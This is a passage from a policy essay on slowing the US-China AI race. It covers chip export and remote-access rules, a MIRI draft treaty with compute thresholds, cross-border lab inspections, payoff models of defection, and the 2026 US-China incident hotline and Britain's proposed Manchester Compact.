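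Six months is a realistic gap to use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the US alone might gain about that much time before the nearest Chinese company caught up. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. The gap to leading companies' unreleased models is larger.

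A ban on chips is easy to evade if outsiders can rent them. A US rule meant to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears they could be passed on to China.

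Every restriction also encourages the outsider to develop its own replacement for what it can no longer buy. The H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks this is because they are trying to build their own chips, and he thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is right, the restrictions will remain effective for some time. They will become less effective as Chinese chips improve.

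Closing markets to countries outside the agreement is the nearest equivalent to the Montreal restrictions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests banning imports of AI services from those countries. Like other rules on sales, such a ban would have little effect on a company that uses its best models internally or works for its own government. It also wouldn't stop people from downloading open-weight models, and the developers of those models may earn nothing from these users.

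### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, from the same MIRI team, have drafted an agreement that combines nearly all of these measures. The US and China would lead it through a joint council, and other countries would join over time. It would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The draft limits training runs by the number of operations they use.

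| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶, a hundred times that threshold, so the ban would stop all training at the frontier. People could keep using existing models. Any computing power beyond what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban.

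Better methods could make 10²⁴ operations enough for a dangerous model, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. The ban applies within member countries, and their citizens could not fund, teach or carry out such research anywhere. Verification would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and inspectors could demand access within 24 hours if there were credible concerns.

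Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and to members' markets. If any country, member or not, appeared to be building superintelligence, the coalition would respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. This would be a heavy penalty, whereas countries can usually leave a treaty without one, as Canada did with Kyoto.

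In Barrett's terms, the draft makes staying out increasingly unattractive until every country joins. Whether this works depends on how likely a country thinks it is to win the race before the coalition stops it. Suppose joining is worth 60 to a country, winning the race is worth 75, and being stopped leaves it with 10. It will race only if it puts its chance of winning above about 77 per cent. If winning is worth 200, the threshold falls to about 26 per cent. MIRI Technical Governance Team members recognise this danger, and add that other countries might join the race if they doubted that the coalition could stop the first one.

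The team's comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than intended. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but the team believes that one misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so its agreement would have to prevent every such failure. The agreement also depends on the US and China both wanting it, because no coalition could safely use force against either.

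Detection may already be harder than the draft assumes. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could keep track of the people able to contribute to frontier research, because there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. But AI now does a growing share of that research, so a hidden project would need fewer people in 2026 than in 2025, though it would still need chips to run the AI. The team warned that its proposal would become less effective as AI advanced, and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

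### Inspectors from a rival country

A treaty that only slows development could rely on simpler checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspections", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, enter data centres, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. AI systems would help them search the records. Evaluators already inside American companies have some of this access, but they don't work for a rival government.

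Supporters and sceptics of this idea disagree mainly about what the inspections would have to achieve. Sceptics argue that neither country would accept checks that exposed its trade secrets, and that devices for monitoring chips without revealing their workloads are not ready. A government determined to cheat could extract a chip's secret keys or fake its workload, and preventing this could take years of research. AI Frontiers replies that people inside a company don't need such devices, because they can see which projects staff are working on and which jobs use the most computing power. They could then enforce limits that are hard to check from outside, such as how long AI agents may do research without human supervision.

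The proposal depends on three assumptions about incentives and detection, one of which is that both governments would fear the same dangers, such as mass unemployment, terrorism and out-of-control AI systems, whichever country caused them. As with companies, this fear is enough only if each government believes that its own racing would endanger it too.

Another assumption is that inspections would reveal little that rivals could not already learn. Employees change jobs and talk to each other, and spies can bribe staff or break into computers. The assumption may be true today. But if each side loses secrets worth 5 through inspections, the gain from defecting rises to 20, just as it does with a legal cost of 5. The loss will also grow as companies improve their security, which several are trying to do for good reasons.

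The proposal also assumes that neither country could hide a large project somewhere else. Inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declared, and check satellite images and electricity use for discrepancies. This method has to be very accurate. Suppose a country has 5 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The missing 100,000, if they were as fast as the H100, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. As China makes more of its own chips, the count will depend more on Chinese records.

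AI Frontiers points to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades, even as the Soviet Union collapsed. This shows that enemies can accept intrusive inspections when both sides want a limit. AI research is harder to inspect than warheads, though, because it can be copied onto a disk, and even a list of the work could teach a rival how to build better systems.

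AI Frontiers suggests that if one country refused an agreement, the other could still slow that country's AI development through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Threatening these measures might push a reluctant government towards inspections, but it could also start the conflict that a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

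Opponents of a slowdown argue that an American company that holds back only helps China. President Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. On this view, the loss from restraining alone is far greater than 25, and no rival's promise is trustworthy enough to justify the risk.

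The opposite view is that a lead allows a country to slow down. The leader can offer to slow down for a limited time if its rival does too, and can return to full speed if it finds that the rival has cheated. Suppose the US is six months ahead and would detect a breach within two months. If China kept going at full speed while the US stood still, the US would still be at least four months ahead when it resumed. A country with a one-month lead could not take that risk. Amodei makes the related argument that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

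Both views depend on how quickly a breach is detected. If it takes eight months to find, the six-month lead is gone and the first view is right. The second view also requires a reason for China to agree to stay behind. China might agree because it fears the technology more than second place, or because the offer includes something it wants. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a bargain is easiest when the gap is large enough for the leader to slow down but small enough for the follower to matter.

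Chips are the obvious thing to offer, but the US is not offering them. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls. The incident alert system that the US proposed in September did not include chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Current export controls can slow China down and protect the American lead, but they give China no reason to restrain itself, because it faces them whether or not it holds back. If they lower its payoff by 20 in either case, it still gains 15 by defecting. The Montreal restrictions, by contrast, drew countries in because joining ended them.

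If the US lifted the controls in return for restraint, China could take the chips and then race. The US could reduce that risk by renting out computing power in monitored data centres, which it could switch off, instead of selling the chips. The November rule restricts this kind of remote access by requiring licences, which the government could grant as part of a bargain.

### Hotlines and a compact

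The US and China have so far agreed to something much more modest. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published almost identical wording, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that by 11 November Bessent still had no start date for the channel, but he said the governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

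A hotline could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it does not change what either gains by racing. Officials who talk regularly may also find it easier to negotiate something stronger. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be talking regularly before a crisis starts.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Both countries can keep that agreement while developing AI as fast as they like, because it only limits how they use it. They were further apart on the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called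 for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's statement doesn't bind China until it accepts inspections, but the US would risk little by asking for them. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law.

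Barrett's theory predicts that many countries will sign a broad principle, because it requires little of them. If Burnham wants the compact to limit racing, he will also need to give countries a reason to join and a penalty for staying out. Britain does not control the chip supply chain, but several G20 members together control much of it, along with many of the richest markets. They could agree to open both to countries that accept inspections, with the offer taking effect only once enough countries had signed.
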